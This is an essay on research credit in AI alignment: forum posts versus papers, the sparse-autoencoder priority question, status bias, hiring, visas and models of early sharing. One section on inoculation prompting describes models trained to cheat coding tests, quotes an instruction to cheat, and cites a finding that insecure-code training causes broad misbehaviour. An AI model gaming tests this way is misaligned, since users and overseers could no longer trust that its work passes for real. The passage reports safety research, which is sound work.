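The principle also gives little guidance on how much discussion is enough. Turner's post already cited 14 papers when Hendrycks complained, so it would have passed a simple test of whether it cited others' work. People still argued for days about one footnote. Hendrycks's other rule, that the closest work deserves the longest comparison, would have been more useful for both posts.

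### Drafts and flag-planting

Hendrycks also worried that if forum posts could establish priority, researchers would be in an "arms race" to publish snippets before doing thorough science. Careful papers take months to write, and a quick post would earn the same credit. In 2024 he said more bluntly that people would have reason to post daily research notes and "flag plant that way", which would put researchers under still more pressure.

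Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, saw the site differently, comparing a post there to a paper submitted to a journal rather than one already published. In Arnold's comparison, comments that point out something missing are the review, and the authors can still fix the post. Another user thought it "kind of silly" to expect a forum post to meet the standards of a peer-reviewed journal. By the end of the 2024 thread, Hendrycks had reached nearly the same position. Hendrycks described LessWrong as a place for rough drafts in which errors will happen, and concluded that the missing citation was not a big deal unless people treated the post as a finished work.

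Both threads support Arnold's comparison to some extent. Turner's team improved its related-work section while people were still commenting, and Arditi's team added one in two days, which is much faster than any conference. But a journal submission usually isn't public until reviewers have approved it, while thousands of people may read a forum post before anyone corrects it. Arnold admitted that LessWrong was also poor at showing readers which posts were finished.

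Neither post looks much like flag-planting. The GPT-2-XL post contained extensive experiments, including some that failed, and *ActAdd: Steering Language Models Without Optimization*, the forum notice for the August preprint, described the paper as the same work with "a few systematic tests" added. The refusal post came closer to flag-planting because it was presented as a preview, which establishes a date. But it included results from several models, and the full paper followed within two months.

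Hendrycks proposed counting only arXiv dates. In the first case, that rule would have made Li's team the first to publish this kind of method, because its preprint appeared in June 2023, before Turner's preprint, even though Turner's team had explained its own method in a forum post, with examples, a month earlier. Such a rule would encourage forum authors to keep their results private until the paper was ready. Turner and colleagues avoided a quarrel by saying that Li's team developed its method independently.

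It would be fairer to credit each post for what it contains, whether a suggestion or a set of results. Someone who posts a guess every day would then gain very little, because whoever does the experiment gets the credit for showing that the guess was right. This matters more now that an AI model can write a plausible research note in minutes. Some incentive to post guesses would remain, since a vague early suggestion can still look prophetic once somebody else has done the work.

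## When a frontier lab and outside researchers publish the same idea

Crediting each work for what it contains is harder when one publisher is much better known than the other. If a frontier lab had blogged about the rival test a month after the university group's preprint, most people would probably have heard of the test from the lab. Merton used the term "Matthew effect" for the way famous scientists get more credit than lesser-known ones for similar work, and a company's name could have the same effect. The lab's version might also get more attention because it is better, since labs have more staff and computing power. Both explanations are plausible for sparse autoencoders, a method that outside researchers and Anthropic each published in autumn 2023.

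### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that tries to undo superposition by pulling apart the overlapping concepts in a model's activations. It converts the list of activations from one layer, x, into another list, c, which is usually longer and consists mostly of zeros, and then tries to rebuild x from c. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this version:

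c = ReLU(Mx + b)

rebuilt x = Mᵀc

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Mᵀ is the grid of numbers M with its rows and columns swapped. Training adjusts M and b to make this total as small as possible:

(squared difference between x and rebuilt x) + α × (sum of the entries of c)

The first part rewards an accurate copy. The second part penalises the network for every entry it uses, with a strength set by α, so it learns to describe each x with only a few entries. Researchers call these entries features and hope each will respond to one recognisable thing. Cunningham and colleagues found one that responded only to apostrophes.

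Neither Anthropic nor the outside researchers invented sparse autoencoders. *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's paper on the method (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), lists earlier uses, including a sparse autoencoder that academics applied to word meanings in 2018 and a related technique that others applied to a 12-layer language model in 2021. The credit at stake was for showing that sparse autoencoders could deal with superposition in language models.

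### From the interim report to Anthropic's paper

In September 2022 Anthropic researchers released "Toy Models of Superposition", which showed how superposition can arise in tiny networks and suggested three ways to deal with it. One was dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI company Conjecture followed up on that suggestion in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which they posted on the forums on 13 December 2022.

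They had made artificial data by mixing features they chose, so they knew which features were in it. To their slight surprise, a very simple autoencoder recovered those features. Their results on a small language model were unclear, and they said so. They published early, without code, so that others could start using the method.

During the spring and summer of 2023, Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Riggs Smith and Robert Huben posted replications and new results. Sharkey supervised the resulting paper, which went onto arXiv on 15 September. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe each feature and then use the description to predict where else the feature would be active. By this test, their features were easier to interpret than those from four simpler methods, though the advantage had almost disappeared by the last layer of the model they studied.

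Anthropic's paper appeared 19 days later, on 4 October.

| | Interim report | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Forum post, December 2022 | arXiv, September 2023, then ICLR 2024 | Anthropic's own website, October 2023 |
| Authors | 3 | 5 | 24 |
| What they studied | Artificial data and a small six-layer language model | Two public language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | A one-layer language model with 512 neurons |
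| Training data for the autoencoder | Mostly artificial examples | 5 to 50 million lists of activations | 8 billion lists of activations |
| Main result | The method recovers known features from artificial data | Its features are easier to interpret than those from simpler methods | A detailed study of thousands of features, most of them interpretable |

The outsiders published more formally, because ICLR's referees accepted their paper. Anthropic published its paper informally, although Bricken's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, which includes the paper, mentions independent review and replication. Neither paper had better evidence on every point, since the outsiders tested larger models that other people already used, while Anthropic examined a much simpler model in far more depth.

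### How Anthropic credited the outsiders

In the introduction to its paper, Anthropic says that the outside researchers "independently investigated" sparse autoencoders in response to "Toy Models". Someone who reads only that far might conclude that both sides had separately followed the same suggestion. Anthropic is more generous in the related-work section, where it says that Sharkey's team "deserve credit" for focusing on the method when Anthropic was exploring it as one of several approaches. It then discusses the outsiders' later posts one by one, which is more than most academic papers do for forum authors.

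At least one of Anthropic's authors knew the interim report well. The report thanks Trenton Bricken for comments. By June 2023 Bricken was at Anthropic and had replicated some of the report's work, according to the forum post *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. The contributions list in Anthropic's paper credits him with first implementing sparse autoencoders at Anthropic and arguing for their use.

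This doesn't prove that Bricken got the idea from the report. Bricken was already studying why neural networks develop sparse activity, and the interim report tests an idea from a 2022 paper by Bricken and others, so ideas evidently went in both directions. But "independently" describes the outsiders' experiments better than Anthropic's, since Anthropic's lead author had read and repeated some of the earlier work.

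Sharkey, who co-wrote both the interim report and the September paper, later wrote in a comment on the report that both teams had used the method it identified, or a slight modification of it. Sharkey presented the two papers as a success for Conjecture's policy of publishing "quick, scrappy results". Despite having an obvious reason to claim more, Sharkey estimated that the report had sped up this line of research by only 0.1 to 4 months.

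A forum user who reviewed the interim report still got the order wrong, apparently taking the outside work for a reproduction of Anthropic's results. Sharkey replied that neither the post nor the September paper could reasonably be called that, given their timing and contents. The reviewer apologised for confusing the chronology, corrected the review, and was "now more impressed" with the post. This was only one person's mistake, but it is the kind the Matthew effect would produce, and it happened even though Anthropic had cited the outsiders properly.

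The overlap doesn't seem to have damaged relations. Sharkey later led *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, whose authors include Joshua Batson, a core contributor to Anthropic's paper.

### How a lab's version gets more attention

A lab starts with a large audience that outside authors rarely have. The interim report scored well on LessWrong, with 150 points, but mostly reached people who already followed the forums. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a page on the company's website, announced the October paper to customers, journalists and anyone else who follows the company.

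Anthropic also had the staff to make its paper attractive. Sharkey's team warned that their post was "not intended to be a polished research product". Some of Anthropic's 24 authors built an interface for browsing the features, with examples from 90 trained autoencoders. Newcomers can click through thousands of features to see what they look like, so it makes sense for a teacher or journalist to link to Anthropic's paper.

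The difference in computing power affected the research itself. A training run for the September paper took less than an hour on one graphics processor. Anthropic trained on at least 160 times as much data and found that more data made the features sharper and easier to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledged that their training method often failed on the model's MLP layers because many features never became active. Anthropic studied this type of layer and reset inactive features during training to reduce the problem. Someone who cites Anthropic for this work is crediting a technical advance, whatever they think of the company.

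Later authors can then spread credit further by copying one another's references. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) introduces the method with four citations in a row: "Toy Models", the interim report, the September paper and Anthropic's paper. Readers can't tell from one paper whether its authors copied the list. But if a list like this becomes standard, copying helps the outside researchers, because people will cite a forum post they might never have found otherwise.

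Shorter explanations often have room for only one name. Ryzhenkov and Volkov, of Palisade Research, wrote in an explainer that Anthropic had shown how to use sparse autoencoders on shallow networks, and they mentioned nobody else in that passage. This was reasonable, since they were introducing a later Anthropic paper that extended the work to larger models. But a reader who first learns of the method there will probably cite Anthropic.

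The outsiders' records are also harder to follow. The September paper dates the interim report to 2023, a year late, even though Sharkey co-wrote both. On arXiv, the paper lists Cunningham first and marks Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Logan Riggs as equal contributors. The conference version, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), lists Huben first and Riggs under the surname Smith. ML Anthology, a site that collects machine learning papers, also provides a citation to Huben and colleagues. Because the paper circulates under two lead names, a reader could easily mistake it for two papers. A database that lists it as two papers will split its citations between them.

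### Experiments with authors' names

To isolate the effect of an author's name, researchers have to change the name and keep the work the same. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) did this with a real economics paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, his former student, who had 42. Smith and Inoua also helped run the experiment.

The team asked about 3,300 researchers to review the paper for a finance journal. Some invitations named only Smith, some named only Inoua, and some gave no name. As *Pandora's Box* explains, the team then randomly gave each person who had accepted without seeing a name one of three versions of the paper. Using only this group mattered because people who agree to review a Nobel laureate's work may already be inclined to like it.

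| Name shown | Accepted the invitation | Recommended rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 38.5% | 23% |
| None | 30.7% | 48% |
| Inoua | 28.5% | 65% |

The paper was the same each time, so its quality can't explain the differences. Compared with no name, Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by 25 percentage points, and Inoua's, which was unknown, raised it by 17. This is a good reason for independent researchers to prefer anonymous review. However, the experiment used only one paper, and few people in any field are as eminent as Smith.

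Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, found a natural experiment at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can propose a standard, and staff announced each proposal by email. Between 2000 and 2003, the staff were so busy that they sometimes replaced some authors' names with "et al". Whether they did so depended on their workload, not on who the authors were.

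Simcoe and Waguespack found that a proposal's chance of publication fell much more when "et al" hid a high-status author, meaning someone who had chaired one of the organisation's working groups, than when it hid an ordinary one. They estimated that the names explained up to two-thirds of the difference in publication rates between high-status and other authors, or up to three-quarters in the version published in 2011. The effect is surprisingly large, because anyone could find the missing names on the proposal's first page.

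Names seem to have helped proposals by attracting attention. The organisation received about 80 new or revised documents a week, averaging 23 pages each, so nobody could read them all. When a chair's name was visible, people discussed the proposal more and its authors revised it more often. Names made no difference to proposals that a working group had effectively commissioned, which people would have read anyway.

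This makes it difficult to separate the effects of fame and quality. If a famous name brings comments that lead to better revisions, the final document may deserve some of its extra success. The same could easily happen with a lab's first draft of an idea. Simcoe and Waguespack also found that published proposals by high-status authors got more citations from within the organisation, but not from patents or academic articles. They tentatively concluded that names were a useful guide to quality, because they would have expected favouritism to let through weaker proposals from famous authors.

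Both studies looked at famous individuals, and an institution's name may matter less. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts that seemed to come from more or less prestigious universities and countries. Prestige had a weak effect on the ratings at most. However, the study did not include computer science or abstracts from companies.

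The evidence from computing points the other way. *The present and future of peer review* describes a computing conference where some reviewers could see authors' names and employers and others couldn't. Those who could were significantly more likely to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* examined 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers to a conference published a smaller share of its papers when reviewers could see names. This second study is weaker evidence because conferences chose their own rules, and those that hide names may differ in other ways.

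These studies all examine how favorably reviewers judge a paper, not who gets credit when two groups have the same idea. Nobody seems to have tested how a frontier lab's name on an alignment paper affects its reception. Researchers could do so cheaply by showing people two summaries of the same method, randomly labeling one as Anthropic's and the other as an independent team's, and asking a week later who came up with the method.

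### Why citation counts can't settle the question

According to *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023), AI papers that companies wrote alone after 2012 averaged 83.6 citations, almost five times as many as papers from universities. Papers with authors from both averaged even more. But most papers in every group received fewer than ten citations, so a small number of highly cited papers must account for much of the difference in the averages.

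In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) studied about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They measured the share of papers that were highly cited, rather than average citations, using a threshold based on the h5-index, a measure of how often a venue's recent papers are cited. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none.

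They identified funding from papers' acknowledgements, so a university paper with a grant from Google counts as industry-funded, while a paper by Google employees that lists no funder may not. The dataset also leaves out NeurIPS, whose papers the database didn't cover, and anything that labs published only on their own websites. Anthropic's paper on sparse autoencoders would have been missing even if the data had gone beyond 2022.

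Several causes could produce these differences. Companies hire researchers who have already done well, and they probably fund the projects that look most promising. They can run experiments that universities can't afford, and release models and tools that others then have to cite. Their names also attract readers. A citation count combines all these effects, and statistical controls help only a little to separate them because, as Simcoe and Waguespack point out, status and quality are closely related and researchers can't measure quality directly.

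Gnewuch and Ruas also found that industry-funded papers increasingly cite other industry-funded papers. This could mean that company researchers pay too little attention to outsiders, or just that they work on similar problems and need one another's results. *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (2023) followed individual ideas from paper to paper to see whether those from companies spread more readily. That is closer to measuring who gets credit, but an idea may spread because of its author's name or because it is useful.

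Citation counts would be particularly misleading for sparse autoencoders. The three works are a forum post, a conference paper with two possible first authors, and an article on a company's website, and a database may handle each differently. People also cite them for different reasons. They may cite Anthropic's paper for the general method, the advice on training, the browsable features or a particular finding.

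A more informative measure would be how often later papers name each group when they say where the method came from. If most credited only Anthropic, the outsiders would have lost credit for the idea, however many citations they had. If most named all three works, Anthropic could have many more citations without having taken credit from the others. The count still wouldn't show why authors had left someone out.

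### Agreeing on a name and a release date

Two groups that learn about each other before publishing can settle much of the question of credit themselves. In October 2025, a LessWrong post called *Inoculation prompting* announced two papers on the same technique, released on the same day. Daniel Tan and colleagues wrote one. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues wrote the other, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), through the Anthropic Fellows Program, and their coauthors included two Anthropic researchers.

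Inoculation prompting is meant for training data that teaches a bad habit along with a useful skill. For example, if a model learns to program from solutions that cheat by passing only the supplied tests, ordinary training would teach it to cheat too. The researchers instead add an instruction to cheat, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case", to every training example. Since the instruction already leads the model to cheat, training puts less pressure on it to start cheating by default. When the researchers remove the instruction, the model cheats much less but has still learned to program.

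According to a footnote in the post, the groups discovered the overlap too late for merging the papers to make sense. They agreed to release their papers together and use the name Tan's group proposed. The post's author was grateful that everyone cared more about the work's impact than about credit. Anthropic's own post credits Tan's group with the name and describes the two projects as concurrent.

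Because both papers call the technique inoculation prompting, anyone who searches for that name should find both. The groups behind causal scrubbing and causal abstraction had not agreed on a shared name, and readers took months to work out how their methods were related. One small drawback is that both titles begin with "Inoculation Prompting", so a citation that omits the subtitle and author names could refer to either paper.

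Releasing the papers together also made their results easy to compare. In the comments, one of Tan's co-authors reported that the technique worked much less well when only half the training data showed the bad behaviour and the added instruction didn't say when to expect it. One of the other paper's authors had also used data that was half good and half bad, but found that the technique worked well with all three instructions they tried. They thought the conflicting results deserved follow-up experiments. If one paper had come out months earlier with a lab's publicity behind it, many readers might have known only that paper's result.

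The agreement settled credit between two groups, but others had similar ideas. "Emergent Misalignment", an earlier paper that the post mentions, showed that a model trained on insecure code starts behaving badly in general. It also reported that this didn't happen if the training prompts asked for insecure code for educational purposes. That is very close to inoculation prompting, though it was only one finding in a paper about something else. Ariana Azarbal and colleagues were also applying the idea to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards instead of examples. Both announcements describe this work as concurrent, and Azarbal also co-wrote the Wichers paper.

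Coordination requires trust, and these groups had good reason to trust each other. In the Navier–Stokes dispute of September 2026, talks about a joint announcement began only days before publication and ended in public accusations. An outsider who contacts a lab also takes a risk, because the lab learns that the idea works and could probably finish a paper before the outsider does. Posting a short preprint first removes most of that risk by giving the outsider a public date. The outsider can still offer the lab a shared name for the idea, mutual citations and a joint announcement of the full results.

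## What credit does for careers and for the choice of where to publish

An outside researcher who has the same idea as a frontier lab may want a job there more than a citation. Whether credit for the idea helps them get the job depends on who is deciding. A research lead who reads the Alignment Forum might interview someone because of a good post, but an immigration officer considering a visa application has probably never heard of the site.

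### Employers and fellowships

The best recent evidence on hiring comes from MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. In late 2025 it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They cared most about recommendations from trusted colleagues who had worked with the candidate, and learned more from these than from credentials, interviews or publications. Many organisations have too few senior researchers to supervise beginners, so they can't risk hiring the wrong person. The interviewees found ordinary academic references little use, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

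MATS has an interest in this conclusion, since its fellows often leave with this kind of recommendation. It describes the report as a summary of impressions, not a quantitative study. But the finding fits what Alex Altair told Transformer about choosing people for Dovetail, a small research team. Altair found it "so much easier" to take someone he already knew than to vet "a random person from the internet".

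A forum post can help a stranger become known. If the Alignment Forum member who promoted Tomasz's post on the rival test later ran an experiment with him, that person could recommend him to an employer. The post would then have helped his career even if no paper ever cited it. Ines is less likely to benefit this way, because people forgot where they read her comment.

Many people who enter the field have published on a forum. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly as a LessWrong post. About half had jobs or internships in alignment, and another 29% were doing independent research. The survey doesn't show that the posts got anyone a job, because MATS didn't compare alumni who wrote posts with those who wrote papers. Successful alumni may also have been more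 willing to reply.

One respondent said that a workshop paper and the skills they had built at MATS "led directly" to a job in alignment. Another wanted to work on projects that connected with other people's research, not just "get some LW upvotes, and then have that result slipped into oblivion".

Even a good conference paper may not be enough to get a job at a frontier lab. MATS mentors assessed 56 participants after the winter 2023–24 programme. They thought 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference, but only 41% could get a job offer from a lab's safety team. Publications matter very little for some safety jobs at labs. The people who build safety research into a lab's products need to know its systems, so labs mostly recruit them from their own engineering staff.

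Getting into a fellowship is difficult too. MATS received about 20 times as many applications in 2025 as three years earlier, according to Transformer, and was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. An unsigned analysis, apparently prepared inside MATS (2026), indicates that reviewers scored applicants' publication records. It also found that references from AI safety organisations were more strongly associated with selection than other references. It is unclear whether forum posts counted towards the publication score.

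MATS uses different measures for different purposes. In a review of a 2024 programme, it reported that 75% of participants had published results, counting papers, forum posts and code together. When it advertised its summer 2026 programme, it listed more than 150 papers, over 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37 (37 of the papers had at least 37 citations each). Applicants who don't know the field can understand those figures more easily than a list of well-received posts.

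### Universities and funders

Doctoral programmes and academic departments usually rely on letters of recommendation and papers in venues their committees recognise. A post on the Alignment Forum may impress a professor who reads the forum, but an applicant can't count on such a professor reading the application.

A forum post could even put some academics off. David Krueger wrote on LessWrong that some claims on the site led established researchers to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", where people are most confident and know least. That was one academic's account of what others thought, and attitudes have probably improved since. Naomi Saphra told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. An applicant with both a preprint and a post should still lead with the preprint, and mention the post if it adds something, such as a useful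 discussion with experts.

Funders' standards are harder to establish. US federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, according to Transformer, so most organisations in the field depend on donors who worry about the dangers of advanced AI. Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, the movement behind the EA Forum. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024. Donors with these ties are much more likely than a government panel to have read a LessWrong post or to know its author. A post therefore probably counts for more with them than with a government panel, though this is an inference.

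### Visas

Governments publish their criteria for skilled-worker visas, so it is easier to see where forum posts might count. In the United States, many researchers apply for an O-1A, a visa for people of extraordinary ability. Applicants need either a major award or evidence that meets at least three of eight criteria, according to Illinois Tech's *O-1A the Best U.S. Work Visa* (2026). The table lists four kinds of evidence from Stony Brook University's *O-1 Status*. The other two columns are inferences about alignment researchers, not official guidance.

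| Evidence | Someone who has only published posts | Someone with reviewed papers |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarly articles in professional journals or major media | Probably has none | Has the obvious evidence |
| Judging other people's work | Can referee papers or judge a hackathon | Can do the same, and gets more invitations |
| Original contributions of major significance, with letters from experts | Needs experts to explain how others used the posts | Can support the letters with citations |
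| A critical role at a distinguished organisation | Depends on the job | Depends on the job |

Illinois Tech calls judging the easiest of the eight criteria to satisfy. A forum author could start with the Alignment Journal, which takes volunteers.

Advisers mostly recommend conventional publication. IFP, a US think tank, suggests writing papers, reviewing them and presenting at leading conferences, though it also mentions contributing to influential software or data repositories. An article in the National Law Review says that AI researchers may rely on publications and citations, while other AI professionals can point to their responsibilities at work. Immigration officials also consider whether an applicant has stood out in their field. So a lab engineer who has never published could have a strong case, while an independent author with several admired posts might struggle.

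The UK's Global Talent visa is for people with exceptional talent or promise. Under *Immigration Rules Appendix Global Talent*, most applicants first need an endorsement, and one way to get it is peer review of their career. According to Irwin Mitchell's *The UK's Global Talent route for researchers and academics*, applicants send a CV, a personal statement and a list of publications, and the endorsing body considers their track record and contributions. Tomasz could describe his post in the statement, but he would need an eminent referee to explain why it mattered.

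Researchers with a senior research post, an individual fellowship or a substantial grant can avoid that process by taking a faster route, according to Mondaq's *A Guide to the Academics and Research Global Talent Visa*. Capital Law's *Global Talent Visa Update* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the UK also began letting more than 100 companies support researchers' applications. Neither route helps a forum author who has no employer or grant.

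### Models of early sharing

Researchers also have to decide when to publish. An author who posts the first half of a project can claim credit for it immediately, but also helps rivals finish the second half. Philosophers of science have modeled this choice.

*Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?* (Boyer, 2013) begins with the laser. In the summer of 1958 Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes had worked out how to make one but hadn't built one. They published the theory and applied for a patent, which they won because a rival, Gordon Gould, applied some months later. But their paper started a race to build the first laser, and Theodore Maiman won it in May 1960.

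In Boyer's model, two equally able scientists work through the same series of steps. In each period, each scientist has a chance p of completing the next step. Whoever publishes a step first gets the credit for it, and the other scientist can then build on it. If all the steps are equally difficult and earn equal credit, even a scientist who cares only about their own credit does better by publishing each step immediately than by saving them all for the end.

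The advice changes if the second step earns much more than the first. For a project with two steps worth v1 and v2, Boyer found that a scientist should keep the first one secret when:

v2 > v1 × (2 − p) / (1 − p)

When the research is hard, p is close to zero and the second step has to be worth about twice as much as the first. To see why, suppose Anna has finished the first step and her rival Ben, who hasn't, always publishes immediately.

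- If Anna publishes, she gets v1 and has an even chance of winning v2. She can expect v1 + v2/2.
- If she waits, she has an even chance of finishing the second step before Ben finishes the first, which would earn her v1 + v2. Otherwise Ben publishes the first step, and she has an even chance of winning v2. She can expect ½ × (v1 + v2) + ½ × (v2/2), or v1/2 + 3v2/4.

Waiting is better when the second step earns more than twice as much credit as the first (v2 > 2v1). Boyer found that waiting is also better when both steps earn the same credit but the second is more than about twice as easy.

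Boyer also imagined a new journal that accepted results half the usual size. If each half earned half the credit, scientists should publish the halves too, at least until writing, reviewing and finding so many small papers took too much effort. Forums are like this journal, except that a half-finished result posted there may earn much less than half the credit.

Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, allowed for any number of scientists working at different speeds. "Communism" here is Merton's name for the norm that scientists should share their findings. Heesen proved that everyone should share each stage immediately if, for every scientist and every pair of stages:

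credit for the earlier stage × speed on it ≥ credit for the later stage × speed on it

Earlier stages must therefore earn at least as much credit per unit of time as later ones. If they do, anyone who keeps a result secret lowers their expected credit.

In one of Heesen's examples, two stages earn 16 units of credit each and one scientist works three times as fast as the other. Both still do best by sharing, and the faster one can expect 24 of the 32 units. In another, the scientists are equally fast, but the second stage takes them a third as long as the first and still earns 16 units, so both should keep the first stage secret. A scientist who shared it while the other didn't could expect only 15 units, against the other's 17.

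Heesen was replying to Michael Strevens, who argued that scientists need an agreement to share because each of them does better by holding back. Heesen's model shows that this isn't always true, but it may not apply to forum posts because it covers only results big enough to publish. Heesen cites surveys in which scientists were much less willing to share anything smaller. Heesen also acknowledges that whoever completes the last stage may get more than their share of the credit. This could easily happen to Ines and Tomasz if the university group gets the credit for the rival test. As a remedy, Heesen suggests giving people credit for smaller contributions.

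### When posting pays

Both models assume that a scientist who publishes first gets full credit, which is often untrue of a forum post. Suppose Tomasz has a new project with two stages. The first is a method, worth V, and the second is a large set of experiments, worth W. He has finished the first and expects to earn:

- c × V + q1 × W if he posts the method now
- q0 × (V + W) if he waits and publishes both stages together

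Here c is the share of normal credit that a post receives, q1 is his chance of finishing the second stage first after posting, and q0 is his chance of being first with both if he waits. Posting earns more when:

c > (q0 × (V + W) − q1 × W) / V

If the two stages are worth 1 each, q0 is 0.6 and q1 is 0.5, then waiting yields 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and posting yields c + 0.5, so posting is better only if c is greater than 0.7. The other rows of the table change some of these values. All the numbers are invented, because nobody seems to have measured how much credit a post receives.

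| Situation | V | W | q0 | q1 | Waiting earns | Posting pays if c is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Tomasz is racing a much faster team | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| He has almost no rivals | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| His post greatly helps a rival | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| The experiments are worth far more | 1 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 1.1 |

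The second row shows why an independent researcher might post early. Tomasz is unlikely to beat a large team to the finished result, so he should take the credit for the method while he can. But a little-known author may have a low c because of the Matthew effect. If he gets only a fifth of the normal credit, posting earns him less than waiting. In the last row, posting wouldn't be worthwhile even with full credit for the method.

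The value of c also depends on who is judging Tomasz. It might be close to 1 with an employer who read the post and admired it, and close to 0 in an application that requires scholarly articles. With the numbers in the starting case, he should post if he wants the job and wait if he mainly needs the articles. A short preprint on the method could serve both goals. If it earned 90% of normal credit, he could expect 1.4 from releasing it now and 1.2 from waiting, though turning the post into a paper would take time.

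The calculation leaves out several benefits of posting. Comments might expose a mistake or suggest a better experiment. If they raised q1 from 0.5 to 0.6 in the starting case, posting would be the better choice whenever c was above 0.6. A post can also attract a collaborator, who may later give Tomasz the kind of recommendation employers want. If he valued that at 0.3, he would need a c of only 0.4. Other researchers can also use the method sooner and avoid reinventing it. Tomasz may care about that a great deal if he thinks the work could make AI safer.

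The calculation also makes waiting look worse than it is, because it assumes he gets nothing unless he finishes both stages first. In practice, a conference might accept a slightly later paper as concurrent work.

### Who gains and who loses

Independent researchers have a lot to gain from forums, because they can publish there without an employer, an endorser or a referee. In the 2024 MATS survey, 40% of respondents had no degree higher than a bachelor's, so people can evidently enter the field without a doctorate. But independent researchers have the most trouble using the credit they earn. They have no employer to support a visa and may have no senior colleague to recommend them. One respondent called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome", and another found working on short-term grants too stressful.

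Students who want academic jobs will eventually need papers. A doctoral student may find it worth spending an afternoon writing up a finished experiment for LessWrong to get comments, but a month spent on a series of posts is harder to justify if it delays a paper for the thesis. Students who would rather work at a safety organisation can post more with less risk to their job prospects, since people there are more likely to read the forums.

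Lab staff can do without publications while they have their jobs, because their colleagues know their work and a high salary counts as evidence for an O-1A visa. But they may have little to show anyone else if the lab keeps their research private. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review process influenced which projects people chose, because nobody wanted to put months into something they couldn't publish. A former OpenAI researcher also said it was much easier to get approval for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its drawbacks. If so, staff who study those drawbacks will find it harder to earn public credit.

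Theorists rely on forums more than experimenters do, since arXiv and the Alignment Journal both restrict the kind of conceptual essay many theorists write. They also have fewer jobs to apply for. In interviews for a 2024 report, MATS found that safety teams at frontier labs mainly wanted "iterators", who can quickly run experiments on an established research programme. There were fewer openings for "connectors", who come up with new research programmes. An organisation often needs only one connector, usually its founder, and hires others to develop that person's idea.

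This may change as AI does more of the experimental work. In the late 2025 interviews, most technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years. But a reader of that report asked what would happen if the jobs never appeared, a reasonable worry for someone choosing a career now. A theorist can improve the odds by proving a theorem or running a small experiment that a conference would accept, even if the main argument stays on a forum.

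### Whether forum reputation keeps the field insular

Supporters of the forums can fairly say that posting there gives unknown people a chance. Anyone can judge a post without asking where its author studied, and a good post can reach the field's leading researchers within days. Academic credentials have their own bias, since a student at a famous university can get a recommendation letter from a famous professor, which most people can't get.

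Transformer warned that in a community where researchers, funders and lab staff are so close, groupthink could pass for truth and a few ideas could dominate. It gave the example of Dan Hendrycks, who considered the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. A forum author who hopes to join this community has a reason to work on what its members already like.

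The sources in this debate are closely connected. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer and also supports MATS, which supplied most of the evidence on hiring. This connection doesn't make either of them wrong, and Transformer disclosed it in an article that criticised the community. But an independent study of who gets hired would be more convincing.

On the present evidence, forums probably make it easier to enter the field, while employers' reliance on personal recommendations keeps it insular. Publishing more papers wouldn't solve this if employers continued to prefer people they knew, but it would still help by reaching academics who don't read the forums and may disagree with most people there.

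Employers could also change how they assess strangers. Some told MATS they would like four-week work trials, which could test four or five times as many people as current fellowships, although the participants would produce less research. Others wanted mentors to write structured evaluations that employers could compare. Trials would help someone like Tomasz more, since he would need a mentor to get an evaluation.
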